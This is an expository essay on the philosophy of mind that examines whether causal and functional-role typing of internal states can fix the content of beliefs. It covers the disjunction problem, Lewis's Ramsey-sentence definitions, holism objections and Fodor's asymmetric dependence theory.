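# Can the functional and causal typing of internal states fix the content of beliefs?

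## State types, contents and the disjunction problem

A belief is a state of mind that represents the world as being some way, and what it represents is its content. If someone believes that there is orange juice in the refrigerator, her belief is true if the juice is there and false if it is not. Together with a wish for juice, the belief helps explain why she walks to the kitchen. Since the 1970s a number of philosophers have tried to explain, without taking content for granted, how a state inside a physical system comes to have it. Causal theorists appeal to what causes the state. On their view, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that kind. Functional-role theorists appeal to how the state is related to other states, both those that lead to it and those it leads to.

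The sign "%" means percent by convention, but no convention fixes what a pattern of firing neurons means, so a theory of thought has to explain its meaning some other way. It also has to explain how beliefs can be false, which is harder. Smoke means fire, and spots mean measles, only where there is fire or measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that causal theorists start from something like the relation between smoke and fire, which leaves no room for falsehood, and hope to arrive at something like the meaning of the sentence, which can be false.

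### Belief, type and content

According to the influential language of thought hypothesis, to believe that there is a dog outside is to stand in a certain psychological relation to an internal symbol that means that there is a dog outside. Even a reader who doubts that the mind contains sentences can use the hypothesis, because it separates three questions that ordinary talk of "the belief that p" doesn't distinguish.

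One question is what makes the state a belief. A person can believe that there is a dog outside, want there to be one, or merely suppose that there is, and the content is the same each time. The usual answer is that a belief plays a particular causal role: it responds to evidence, serves as a basis for inference and combines with desires to produce action. Philosophers often call this role the "belief box", whatever its details turn out to be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* notes. Symbols with all sorts of contents can go into the box, so the belief role alone does not settle what a person believes. Jerry Fodor, who did most to revive the language of thought, assumes a functional theory of believing but not a functional theory of believing that p, in a 1987 passage quoted in Cummins (1989), *Covariance II*.

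A separate question is what gives the symbol its content, and here causal theories and functional-role theories compete.

The remaining question is what makes two states instances of the same symbol. The phrase "dog eats dog" contains two tokens, or particular occurrences, of one type, the word "dog". Yesterday's thought of a dog and today's are likewise two events in the brain, and if they are tokens of one symbol, something must make them so. In this literature, "X" in quotation marks conventionally stands for the symbol and X without them for what it represents. This notation makes the typing question easy to miss, since anyone who writes "X" has already sorted the tokens into types.

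Suppose a woman sees a terrier on Monday, a spaniel on Tuesday and, at dusk on Wednesday, a fox that she takes for a dog. These sightings cause three brain events, *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃. A causal theorist wants to say that dogs cause "X"s, that "X" therefore means dog, and that the woman made a mistake on Wednesday. This requires counting all three events as "X"s. "Dogs cause 'X's" is a generalisation about a type, so we can't make it until we have said which events belong to that type. If we sort the events more finely, so that small differences in firing put *e*₁ and *e*₂ into separate types, the woman has one symbol that terriers cause and another that spaniels cause, and perhaps none for dogs. If *e*₃ belongs with neither, it is a token of a further type, "Y", which foxes at dusk cause, and by the causal theorist's own reasoning "Y" means fox at dusk. The woman then made no mistake on Wednesday,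 even though the animals, the brain events and the causal links between them are the same under both sortings.

Fodor (1984) came close to this point in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* when he objected to Dennis Stampe, one of the founders of causal theories. Stampe held that the rings in a tree stump represent the tree's age, and that rings made by wood-boring insects would misrepresent it. Fodor replied that the insects' marks may not be tree rings but only look like them, just as marks the wind traces in desert sand may look like an English sentence without being a token of one. People rule out the wind's marks because nobody intended to write anything, but a causal theorist may not appeal to intentions. Stampe was therefore not entitled to the criterion he assumed for being a token of a representation type. Yet Fodor opened the same paper by listing type and token among the matters he would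 not worry about. The same difficulty applies equally to "dogs cause 'X's".

### Three ways of sorting tokens

Physical typing sorts tokens by concrete properties, such as the shape of a written mark, the pattern of neural firing or, in an artificial network, activation values. Functional typing sorts them by their causes and effects, whatever they are made of. Semantic typing sorts them by what they mean, so two tokens share a type if both represent, say, dogs.

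According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no defenders of a language of thought now accept physical typing, mainly because they think very different physical systems can share a mental state. Functional typing is the most popular choice, but they still disagree about how much of a symbol's role should count, and no scheme is widely accepted.

Semantic typing is useful in everyday psychology, which groups two people together because both believe that it will rain, whether or not their brains match. Tyler Burge has pointed out that a type is only a scheme for classifying things, and that there is nothing magical about classifying by meaning, though some philosophers find it mysterious that a symbol could have its meaning as part of its nature. But psychology needs a finer scheme than sameness of reference. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, yet a person can believe that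 Hesperus is Hesperus without believing that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Semantic typing, though, is circular when used to explain content. Suppose "X" is defined as the type whose tokens mean dog. "Dogs cause 'X's" then means that dogs cause states that mean dog. That may well be true, but it cannot explain how those states came to mean dog, because one has to know which states mean dog before one can pick out the effects. A defender of semantic typing can still hope to reduce meaning to causal facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But those facts would have to concern neural states, or states sorted in some other non-semantic way, and types based on meaning would be a result of the explanation. So a causal theorist has to choose between physical and functional typing.

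### The naturalistic condition

Fodor gave the ban on circularity its standard formulation. He asked for a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no intentional or semantic expressions, such as "means", "refers to", "is true of" or "intends". He asked for this because he worried that we might never be able to fit meaning into the natural order. The requirement excludes, for example, Paul Grice's account of meaning, which explains what a speaker means by an utterance through the effect that the speaker intends it to have on an audience. That may be correct about speech, but it leaves the content of the intention unexplained.

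Fodor admitted in a note that there is no general test for which expressions count as semantic, and that intuition has to decide. Cummins found a worse problem, which is that the condition of avoiding such expressions is too easy to meet. Suppose a dog caused an "X" on some occasion O, through some mechanism M. We can then say that "X" means dog if M would produce an "X" when operating on a dog in circumstances like those of O. This formula contains no semantic words, but it explains very little. Cummins compares it to defining caloric, the heat fluid of early chemistry, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. If M works by drawing inferences from stored representations, as computational psychologists suppose, then the formula relies on representation without using the word.

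The objection seems right, at least as a limit on what the vocabulary test can show. It also applies to typing. If a theorist selects the relevant features of a symbol's role by first asking what the symbol means, describing those features in causal language meets the wording of the condition but not its purpose.

### Why causes?

Causal theories were developed to replace the idea that thoughts represent things by resembling them. Stampe's "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation" (1977) is the usual starting point. It argues against resemblance with the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Fodor added that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not, since a sitter resembles her portrait but does not represent it. Causation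 avoids both problems because it singles out Judy and runs in only one direction, from sitter to portrait. It is also as much a part of nature as anything is.

The simplest theory along these lines is what Fodor named the crude causal theory. In Cummins's statement of it, a symbol token denotes its cause, and a symbol type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. The theory has two problems. Many dogs never cause anyone to think of a dog, and some things other than dogs do. Fodor thought the first problem was deeper, but the second has received far more attention in the literature.

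### The disjunction problem

Suppose that dogs cause "X"s in a woman's mind, and that a fox seen in poor light causes one too. The natural description, that she mistook the fox for a dog, presupposes that "X" means dog. The causal facts fit the hypothesis that "X" means dog or fox at least as well, and on that hypothesis her thought was true. If, say, dogs caused ninety-five of her last hundred "X"s and foxes caused five, then "dog" covers ninety-five of them and "dog or fox" covers all hundred. A theorist who assigns to each symbol whatever it correlates with best must therefore choose the disjunction, and can do the same for every apparent error. This is the disjunction problem. Cummins argues that any reason the crude causal theorist has for seeing a mistake is a better reason for redescribing the content, so the theory implies that nobody ever misrepresents anything.

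Cummins rejects the obvious reply that foxes do not cause "X"s reliably. He argues that they do once the circumstances are described in enough detail, since the same light, distance and angle would presumably produce the same mistake again. Some mistakes are also perfectly regular. If a person always mistakes shrews for mice, then shrews reliably cause the mouse symbol in that person.

Foxes are only one kind of unwanted cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests causal theories against four kinds, each of which could wrongly add something to the content of "X".

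| Unwanted cause of "X" | Example | Content to be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | A fox at dusk, a wolf, a papier-mâché dog | dog or fox |
| Brain interventions | LSD, a microelectrode, a tumour | dog or microelectrode |
| Questions that prompt the thought | "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" | dog or question about Fido |
| Intermediate causes | The pattern that a dog casts on the retina, the vibration of the eardrum when it barks | dog-like retinal pattern |

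These cases need different treatment, so a solution to one often fails on another. The fox causes an error, which a theorist might hope to exclude by considering only good viewing conditions. A question about Fido causes no error, since the person who hears it properly thinks of dogs, with no dog in sight and under normal conditions. The microelectrode bypasses the senses, so restricting the viewing conditions doesn't exclude it either. The retinal pattern raises a different problem because it is present even when everything goes well. Whenever a person sees a dog and correctly thinks of one, the near (or proximal) cause on the retina and the remote (or distal) cause in the garden both help produce the thought, and the causal theorist has to explain why the thought is about the dog rather than the retinal pattern.

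A corresponding difficulty concerns the symbol. Mariano argues in *Double Disjunctivitis* that two or more symbols may each have a lawful connection to the same property. The sight of a dog might regularly produce one brain state and the sound of barking another. The law connecting dogs with brain states does not determine whether these are two symbols for dogs or one symbol in two physical forms, which depends on how the theorist sorts tokens into types.

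### From Stampe and Dretske to Fodor

Stampe had already seen in 1977 that only some causes of a representation are relevant to its content, and that a blow to the head, for instance, should not count. He suggested that the relevant causes are those that operate under normal conditions, and that a thing's function might help to identify them.

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) gave causal theories a more exact form. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information by conditional probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

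P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1,

and the probability given *k* alone is less than 1, where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A gas gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. On this definition there is no false information, and the fox makes trouble immediately. If foxes sometimes cause "X"s, then an "X" does not carry the information that a dog is present. At best it carries the information that a dog or a fox is.

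Dretske refuses to lower the threshold to a probability of 0.9, for two reasons. First, a signal could then carry the information that *s* is F and the information that *s* is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that *s* is both, since the joint probability might fall below 0.9. Second, information could be lost along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 likely and B makes A 0.91 likely, C may make A less than 0.9 likely, even though each link meets the threshold.

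Requiring certainty preserves information along a causal chain, but a signal then carries information about every link. The sound reaching a listener's ear carries the information that the doorbell is ringing and also that someone is pressing the button. Similarly, a brain state could carry information about both the retina and the dog a person sees, so Dretske needed a further rule to determine which information is the state's content.

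Dretske also appealed to learning to explain error. While a person is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher ensures that the signals are good and that only dogs produce "X"s. The symbol thereby acquires the function of carrying information about dogs. After the lessons, a fox may trigger an "X", which is false because it fails to perform that function.

Fodor objected that this overlooks what would have happened if a fox had wandered in during the training. If a fox in poor light causes an "X" afterwards, it would presumably have caused one then too, so the training linked "X" to dogs or foxes. Dretske could not easily dismiss merely possible causes, because he relied on them himself. Fodor reports him as holding that someone who learns "water" only from XYZ, a fictional liquid that looks just like water, on a planet that also contains H₂O, has a concept that covers both. One could reply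 that the teacher would have corrected the response to the fox. But then the teacher's intention to reward only responses to dogs would be fixing the content, which the naturalistic condition rules out.

Fodor's 1984 paper gave the disjunction problem its best-known form, though he did not intend it to refute causal theories, which he thought were "the best hope we have" for a science of belief. At that stage he leaned towards a solution based on natural functions, and was prepared to accept that beliefs formed in suitably normal circumstances cannot be false. The solution for which he became known, asymmetric dependence, came in *Psychosemantics* (1987), with a fuller version in 1990. On this proposal, foxes cause "X"s only because dogs do, and not the other way round.

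Fodor pressed the disjunction problem against causal theories and proposed asymmetric dependence as his answer. One objection to that answer, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that a microelectrode could cause an "X" whether or not dogs ever did. If they are right, Fodor's solution fails, and every other causal theorist still has to solve the disjunction problem.

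## Functional-role theories: content from a state's place in a network

The disjunction problem arises because too many things cause a symbol. Functional-role theorists hold that a symbol instead gets its content from its place among the thinker's other states. If they are right, a fox that happens to cause an "X" makes no difference to what "X" means. Applied to symbols, the view is called conceptual role semantics. Gilbert Harman, Hartry Field, Ned Block and Brian Loar all developed forms of it in the 1970s and 1980s, and David Lewis worked out the standard way to define mental states by their roles.

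### Where role works well

Logical symbols are the best case for functional-role theories. Nothing in the environment is an "and", so it is hard to say what ought to cause the symbol, but its role in reasoning is easy to state. As David Chalmers explains in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, a symbol stands for conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q leads a thinker to accept the compound that joins them with the symbol, and accepting the compound leads her to accept both P and Q.

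Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, does the same for "if". Suppose someone's language of thought contains the sentence "If Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal". Combined with "Felix is a cat", this sentence tends to produce "Felix is an animal", and combined with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat". When the question arises whether Felix is an animal, the conditional sentence tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat". Producing sentences and starting searches are causal processes, so the account meets the naturalistic condition. Some ordinary concepts seem to allow a similar account. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, a role theorist can say that to have the concept *vixen* is to be prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen".

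Functional role also distinguishes thoughts that have the same reference. Block might believe that Ned Block is about to be run over without realising that he is Ned Block, perhaps because he thinks he is Napoleon. That belief will not make him jump, but the belief he would express as "I am about to be run over" will. Two different people who each think "I am about to be run over" will both jump. Grouping thoughts by role therefore helps predict what people do.

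Field offered an exact criterion, which Block reports. For a given thinker, sentences A and B have the same conceptual role if and only if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C.

Someone who doesn't know that Cicero was Tully may think that "Cicero is in the forum" makes "Cicero orates" more likely, but not "Tully orates". The last two sentences therefore differ in role, though they are about the same man. Defining role by conditional probabilities idealises a great deal. Harman calculated that a thinker who reasoned with them would need about a billion to handle thirty pieces of evidence, which is roughly 2³⁰, the number of ways in which thirty propositions can be true or false together. No one reasons like that, but if conceptual role covers how people actually reason, it may have to include the gambler's fallacy. Block declines to choose between the idealised and actual versions.

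Any functional-role theory has to leave out some of a state's causes and effects. Block compares a symbol's conceptual role with the culinary role of herring, which includes what bears on human dining but not the herring's power to amuse penguins. For symbols, the causal links that count are those involved in inference, decision and similar processes. Block (1997) makes clear in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that these include possible links as well as actual ones.

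### The Ramsey-Lewis method

Defining mental states by what they do appears circular. Beliefs and desires lead to action only in combination, so the definition of each has to mention the other. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, avoids the circle by defining all the states at once, using a technique named after Frank Ramsey.

Lewis introduces the idea with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each did. The listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z beyond this story. If they later learn that it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

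The same method works on a simple mind. Imagine an animal with a smell receptor on each side of its head and three mental states: L, a belief that there is food on the left; R, a belief that there is food on the right; and H, a desire for food. We first write down a theory of how these states behave.

- Stimulation of the left receptor causes L, which ends when the stimulation ends.
- Stimulation of the right receptor causes R, which ends when the stimulation ends.
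- An empty gut causes H, and a full gut ends it.
- L and H together cause a left turn, and R and H together cause a right turn. None of the three causes a turn alone.

We then join these clauses into one long sentence, T[L, R, H], and replace the names of the mental states with variables:

T[x, y, z].

The only descriptive words left are ones that we understood beforehand, such as "receptor", "gut", "turn" and "cause". Lewis calls these the O-terms, for "old" or "original". Next we add quantifiers, which gives the theory's Ramsey sentence:

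∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z].

It says that some three states are related to each other, to the receptors, to the gut and to the turns in the way that the theory describes. Lewis also requires that only one trio fit. If two did, "L" would be like "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons. Given a unique trio, the definition follows:

L = the first member of the only trio that satisfies T[x, y, z],

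and R and H are the second and third members. No mental term appears on the right-hand side, so the circle has gone. If an anatomist then discovers that neural states N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the trio in question, it follows logically that L is N₁.

Lewis proposes using the platitudes of everyday psychology as the theory for human beings. Some of these may be false, so he lets the definition pick out whatever states make most of them true. The definition also leaves open what the states are made of, so different neural states could occupy the same role in different species.

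### Belief or desire, p or q

In the toy animal, we can easily tell belief from desire by their roles. L comes and goes with outside signals, as a response to evidence should, and determines which way the animal turns. H arises from a bodily need, lasts until the animal eats, and determines whether it turns at all. If we swapped the two names, the theory would be false.

L and R also have different roles, since L is connected to the left receptor and R to the right. This makes them distinct states, but it doesn't make L a belief about food. "A belief that there is food on the left" was only a gloss on the letter L, and we lost it when we replaced L with x. Suppose the receptor responds to a chemical that both ripe fruit and a poisonous mushroom give off. L could then represent food on the left, fruit or mushroom on the left, the chemical, or just activity in the left receptor. T is equally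 true whichever of these we choose.

If we also drop the receptors and the turns and keep only the links inside the animal, nothing distinguishes L from R. All that remains is one state that combines with each of two others. Swapping those two leaves the pattern unchanged, so two assignments satisfy the theory and, on Lewis's requirement, "L" and "R" name nothing.

Lewis suggests in a note that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. He did not try to list a separate role for every belief, since there are as many beliefs as propositions. One platitude would then be that, for any p, someone who wants p and believes that doing A will bring it about tends to do A. We can replace "wants" and "believes" with variables, but "p" remains. The resulting definition of belief takes propositions for granted and doesn't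 explain why a particular brain state relates its owner to one proposition and not another.

The comparison with temperature suggests why this gap matters. Physics alone does not assign a warm room the number 20 (Celsius) or 68 (Fahrenheit), because people chose the scales. Nobody chose a scale for thoughts, so something else has to match states with contents. Lewis himself appeals to the best interpretation of the whole system. In the version that Stalnaker (2004) calls global descriptivism in *Lewis on Intentionality*, the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is the admissible one that comes closest to making it true. Stephen Stich makes a similar division in *A Content Theory of Belief*, where a causal role makes a state a belief and a separate relation, sameness of content, determines which belief it is.

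### Newman's objection

A larger network does not help by itself, although a role theorist might reply that the toy animal is too simple and that each belief would have a distinctive place in a mind with thousands of states. The reason comes from Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but not its qualities. Newman's *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) replied that if we know only the world's structure, we know almost nothing about it.

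Newman counts two groups of things as having the same structure if their members can be paired so that a relation holds between two members of one group exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever the people know each other, the diagram has the same structure as the group. But we can also pair the dots of any diagram with *n* dots with any *n* things, and define R as the relation that holds between two things exactly when a line joins their dots. With respect to R, the things have the structure of the diagram. So if we say of the world only that some relation gives it a certain structure, we specify only how many things it contains.

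One could object that R is just a list of pairs and not a real relation. Newman answers with four events, which he names a, α, β and γ, and a structure that links a to each of the others. The real relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" produces this structure. The relation is trivial, but Russell could not exclude it on that ground, since he claimed to know nothing about such relations except which things they hold between. Newman concludes that we must have direct knowledge of at least one relation among unperceived events, which he calls causal proximity.

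Lewis's definitions avoid this objection because he replaces the names of states with variables but leaves "cause" as it is. Three arbitrary states will not satisfy T, since the states must actually cause the turns. If he had also replaced "cause" with a variable, his definitions would require little more than that the animal have three states somehow related to its inputs and outputs.

Links among symbols do not by themselves link the symbols to the things they represent. If a theorist says only that symbols represent things arranged in the same pattern, any large enough collection of things will qualify. The theorist can narrow the options by requiring that inferences among symbols match entailments among their contents, but some symbols could still swap contents and meet this requirement.

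If we classify weather by rain and wind, there are four possible situations: rainy and windy, only rainy, only windy, and neither. We can treat a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true, so that one proposition entails another when its set lies inside the other's. If we swap "only rainy" and "only windy" throughout, the proposition that it is raining becomes the proposition that it is windy, and vice versa, but every entailment survives. A symbol with all the deductive links of "it is raining" could therefore just as well mean that it is windy. Adding more situations doesn't help, because any reshuffling of them preserves entailment. But inferential role does fix the meaning of "and", because the conjunction of two propositions is always the overlap between their sets, however we shuffle the situations. That made "and" a favourable example, but the result doesn't carry over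 to beliefs about the weather.

Block runs into the same difficulty with "cat" and "dog". If the only inferences that count are those that look true by definition, such as the inference to "animal", the two symbols have the same role. A theorist can still tell them apart within one mind, since being a cat entails not being a dog. But when we compare two minds, each has a pair of mutually exclusive animal symbols, and these inferences don't determine which symbol in one pair matches which symbol in the other.

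### Fodor and Lepore on holism

The obvious remedy is to count more inferences. People infer "purrs" from "cat" and "barks" from "dog", which distinguishes "cat" from "dog" if the theorist can fix what "purrs" and "barks" mean. But it is hard to say where to stop. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't. If that makes their "tiger" symbols differ in content, they can't disagree about whether tigers are dangerous, because they don't mean the same thing by "tiger".

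Jerry Fodor was an early proponent of functionalism about mental states, but he argued against every version of conceptual role semantics, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* reports. *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, by Fodor and Lepore, presents his best-known argument against it. The argument starts from the idea that some of a symbol's inferential links help to fix its content. Many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, think that no principle separates these links from the ones that merely reflect what the thinker believes about the world. If so, the argument continues, all the links help to fix content. But no two people accept exactly the same inferences, so no two people share a content, and no one keeps a content for long, because learning something new changes the links. Psychology could not then generalize about people who believe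 that it will rain, since there would be at most one such person.

The argument as it stands has a gap. There is no sharp line between short people and tall people, but it doesn't follow that everyone is tall. A role theorist could say that some inferences clearly matter to content, some clearly don't and others are borderline. She would still need a reason for sorting inferences this way, and Block, who does not use a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, does not offer one. Field's criterion is holistic because a single difference in conditional probability makes two roles different. Some role theorists accept holism. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, takes the meaning of an expression to be its role in the complete system of expressions.

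Fodor and Lepore's other argument is that roles do not combine as contents do. The content of "brown cow" depends only on the contents of "brown" and "cow" and on how they combine. But suppose someone thinks brown cows are dangerous and has no such view about cows or brown things in general. Her inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the role of the whole phrase, but the roles of the two words don't determine it. One can reply that only inferences that hold by definition belong to content, and that one such inference, from "brown cow" to "cow", does follow from the parts. This reply requires separating inferences that hold by definition from the rest, which Quine's followers say nobody can do.

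Another response is to type beliefs by their potential interactions. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich considers a man called Otto who believes that all men are mortal and has never heard of Socrates. Otto therefore never infers that Socrates was mortal, but he would if he also believed that Socrates was a man. Because this account counts potential interactions, Otto can share a belief with Stich even though their other beliefs differ.

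This reduces the threat of holism, but it goes too far if we apply it consistently. Someone who infers "dangerous" from "tiger" does so because she believes that tigers are dangerous. Other people would draw the same inference if they had that belief, so the inference doesn't distinguish her from them. The same is true of the inference to "animal", if it rests on a belief that tigers are animals. But once we set aside every inference that depends on a further belief, "tiger" and "lion" have the same role. Given the belief that lions are striped, "Leo is a lion" leads to "Leo is striped", just as "Leo is a tiger" does given the belief that tigers are striped. So if the theorist includes the surrounding beliefs, people rarely share contents, and if she excludes them, Newman's kind of exchange becomes possible again.

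Stich also gives a reason to think that ordinary belief ascription is partly holistic. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked Mrs T, a young woman at the time, who later worked for Stich's family. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still report that McKinley had been assassinated, but she couldn't say what an assassination was, what dying is or whether McKinley was alive. Stich asks us to suppose that she had lost only her memory and could still reason normally. If her old beliefs were restored, the remaining state would then interact with them just as before, so its potential role is unchanged. Yet nearly everyone Stich asked denied that she still believed that McKinley had been assassinated.

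If they are right, any theory should allow that a belief depends partly on the beliefs around it, and Fodor and Lepore can't treat all holism as a defect. Stich himself warns, however, that intuitions about such cases change with how the question is framed, and the case shows when people are willing to say "believes", but the notion they express with that word may not be the one psychology needs.

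### Similar contents

Block responds to the holism problem by suggesting that a scientific account of meaning should replace the choice between same and different meanings with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, just as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. Some intuitions favour this. Stich imagines future scientists whose theory of hydrogen is very different from ours, and asks whether they share our belief that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. He finds that most people without a philosophical theory to defend want to answer "yes and no". A graded notion would also let psychologists generalise over people whose beliefs are similar enough.

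It is hard to say how to measure the similarity. Suppose one person links "tiger" to "animal", "striped", "Asian" and "dangerous", and another links it to "animal", "striped", "Asian" and "endangered". They share three links out of five, so we might put the similarity at 0.6. But this calculation assumes that "animal", "striped" and "Asian" mean the same for both people, and if content is holistic they do not. We could compare those symbols by their links in turn, but the same question would arise about the symbols at the other ends of those links. Comparing the shapes of the two networks, without assuming that any symbols match in content, avoids the regress but brings back the confusion of cats with dogs. Similarity can therefore soften holism only if something other than role fixes the content of at least some symbols. Block says that he has no criterion of identity for roles, and that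 his view is more a framework for a theory than a theory.

### Two-factor theories

Reference could supply what narrow role leaves out. Block, Loar and Colin McGinn each combine a narrow role, which lies entirely inside the thinker, with a second component that relates symbols to the things they are about. On this view, we should not expect narrow role alone to determine truth conditions, so its failure to do so is no objection.

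The motive for narrow role comes from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the look-alike liquid XYZ takes the place of water. Suppose, Block says, that he and his exact physical duplicate on Twin Earth are each standing in front of a swimming pool when they discover that their trousers are on fire. Each thinks "Water puts out fires" and jumps in. Their thoughts refer to different liquids, but the same explanation seems to apply to both jumps, and narrow role is what the thoughts have in common.

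This also answers Fodor's objection to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who had identified meanings with procedures for manipulating symbols. Fodor pointed out that if "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" meant "find out whether a certain sentence occurs in a certain library book", it would not be a question about Napoleon. Block replies that the procedures give only the narrow part of the meaning, and the referential part makes the question about Napoleon. Fodor also observed that he could share the concept of water with a blind version of himself, although the concept would have a different role for each of them. Block agrees that the main thing they share is probably that they refer to the same stuff.

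These replies succeed because they use the second component to connect thoughts to the world. Block says that this component could be a causal theory of reference, but that its exact nature doesn't matter for his purposes. It does matter for the disjunction problem. Dretske had complained that no amount of processing can create meaning out of elements that represent nothing. Block answers that his theory includes the ingredient Dretske thinks is missing, and adds functional role to it. But if that ingredient is Dretske's account of how symbols carry information about the world, Block's theory inherits the disjunction problem.

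On Block's account, narrow meaning is also supposed to determine a function from a thinker's context to what her symbols refer to. The function for "I" is clear, since it takes each context to the person thinking in it. The function for "water" is supposed to yield H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. But the woman from the previous section is surrounded by dogs, which often cause "X", and foxes, which occasionally do. One function takes this context to dogs, and another takes it to dogs or foxes. Block's description of the function doesn't settle which of them her narrow role determines, so it doesn't solve the disjunction problem.

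### Roles that reach into the world

Harman rejects the division into two components because he thinks conceptual role already includes relations to things outside the body. On his view, something is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and something is the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. In a passage in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he calls his theory "nonsolipsistic" but adds that the word is redundant, because conceptual role can't be purely internal.

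A wide role of this kind easily distinguishes the symbol for cats from the symbol for dogs, since one is involved in seeing cats and the other in seeing dogs. But it does so by citing causes, and Harman has to decide which ones count. Block gives the example of a traveller from Earth who lands in a body of XYZ on Twin Earth and radios home that there is water all around. The traveller's "water" is then causally connected with XYZ, so his message ought to be true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false. He says the role of "water" involves the substance the traveller refers to in a normal context. This is close to Stampe's appeal to normal conditions and has the same weakness, since the theorist has to identify normal contexts without first asking what "water" means. If normal contexts are just the usual ones, a person who always mistakes shrews for mice has a mouse symbol that normally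 responds to both.

Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms, and Harman explains this by including in the role of "elm" its role in the minds of experts who can. A person may also refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation about him, even if most of what she believes about him is false. Block argues that to cover this case, Harman would have to extend the role of "Aristotle" back from speaker to speaker into the distant past. The account of the part of the role outside the body would then look like an ordinary theory of reference, and the part inside would be Block's narrow role. Block says it is up to Harman to show that his theory differs from Block's in more than wording.

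Functional role may still provide some evidence against the view that "X" means dog or fox. Suppose the woman walks closer, sees the animal clearly and replaces "X" with "Y", the symbol that foxes usually cause in daylight. If "X" meant dog or fox and "Y" meant fox, "Y" would support "X" and she would have no reason to withdraw "X". She treats the two symbols as exclusive, which counts against the disjunctive content.

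This argument is better than any based on counting causes, but it assumes that "Y" means fox. Suppose instead that "X" means "dog, or fox at dusk" and "Y" means "fox in good light". Nothing is both at once, so the symbols are still exclusive. On this assignment, the woman's thought at dusk was true, and her only mistake was deciding later that it had been false. A theorist who prefers the natural assignment has to explain why the error lies in what the fox caused at dusk and not in the later correction. The links between "X" and "Y" do not settle this, so the explanation has to come from how dogs and foxes cause the two symbols.

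## Fodor's theory: asymmetric dependence between causal laws

On Fodor's proposal, foxes cause "X"s only because dogs do. A fox at dusk causes an "X" because it looks like a dog, and the resemblance would not matter if dogs could not cause "X"s. But dogs would still cause "X"s if the woman never again mistook a fox for a dog. In general, a symbol represents the one cause whose link to it all the other links depend on.

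Fodor came to think it a mistake to look for special circumstances in which only dogs cause "X"s, because symbols have many kinds of cause even when nothing goes wrong. Boghossian notes in *Naturalizing Content* that the thought that platypuses aren't mammals might lead someone to think that cows are. The second thought is still about cows. Fodor calls this feature of symbols robustness. Smoke lacks it, since a natural sign means whatever reliably causes it. According to *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998), Fodor requires any naturalised theory of meaning to explain robustness, and he offers asymmetric dependence as his own explanation.

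### Fodor's conditions

Fodor's fullest statement of the theory dates from 1990. In the version that Uslu (2024) quotes in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, "X" means X if these conditions hold:

- It is a law that Xs cause "X"s (the information condition).
- Xs have actually caused some "X"s (the actual-history condition).
- For every property Y other than X, if Ys as such cause "X"s, their doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs' causing "X"s (the asymmetric-dependence condition).

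The dependence must be synchronic, meaning that it holds between the laws at a single time. Adams and Aizawa think the theory also implicitly requires that things other than Xs cause some "X"s. Without this robustness condition, a sign with only one kind of cause would trivially meet the asymmetric-dependence condition, and smoke might count as a symbol for fire.

Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, traces how Fodor's list of conditions changed. The 1987 version contained only the information and asymmetric-dependence conditions. In 1990 Fodor used robustness to answer an objection but left it out of his final statement of the theory that year, and in 1991 he appealed to it again. He introduced the actual-history condition tentatively in 1990, soon treated it as a firm part of the theory, and gave it up in 1994.

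Unlike the basic laws of physics, Fodor's laws, such as "Dogs cause 'X's", hold only when other things are equal. This law also concerns one woman's symbol, so learning or a head injury could create or destroy the law. Strictly, it relates the property of being a dog to the property of causing "X"s, which is why the asymmetric-dependence condition includes the words "as such". For example, small horses reliably cause the horse symbol, but probably because they are horses, in which case there is no separate law about small horses.

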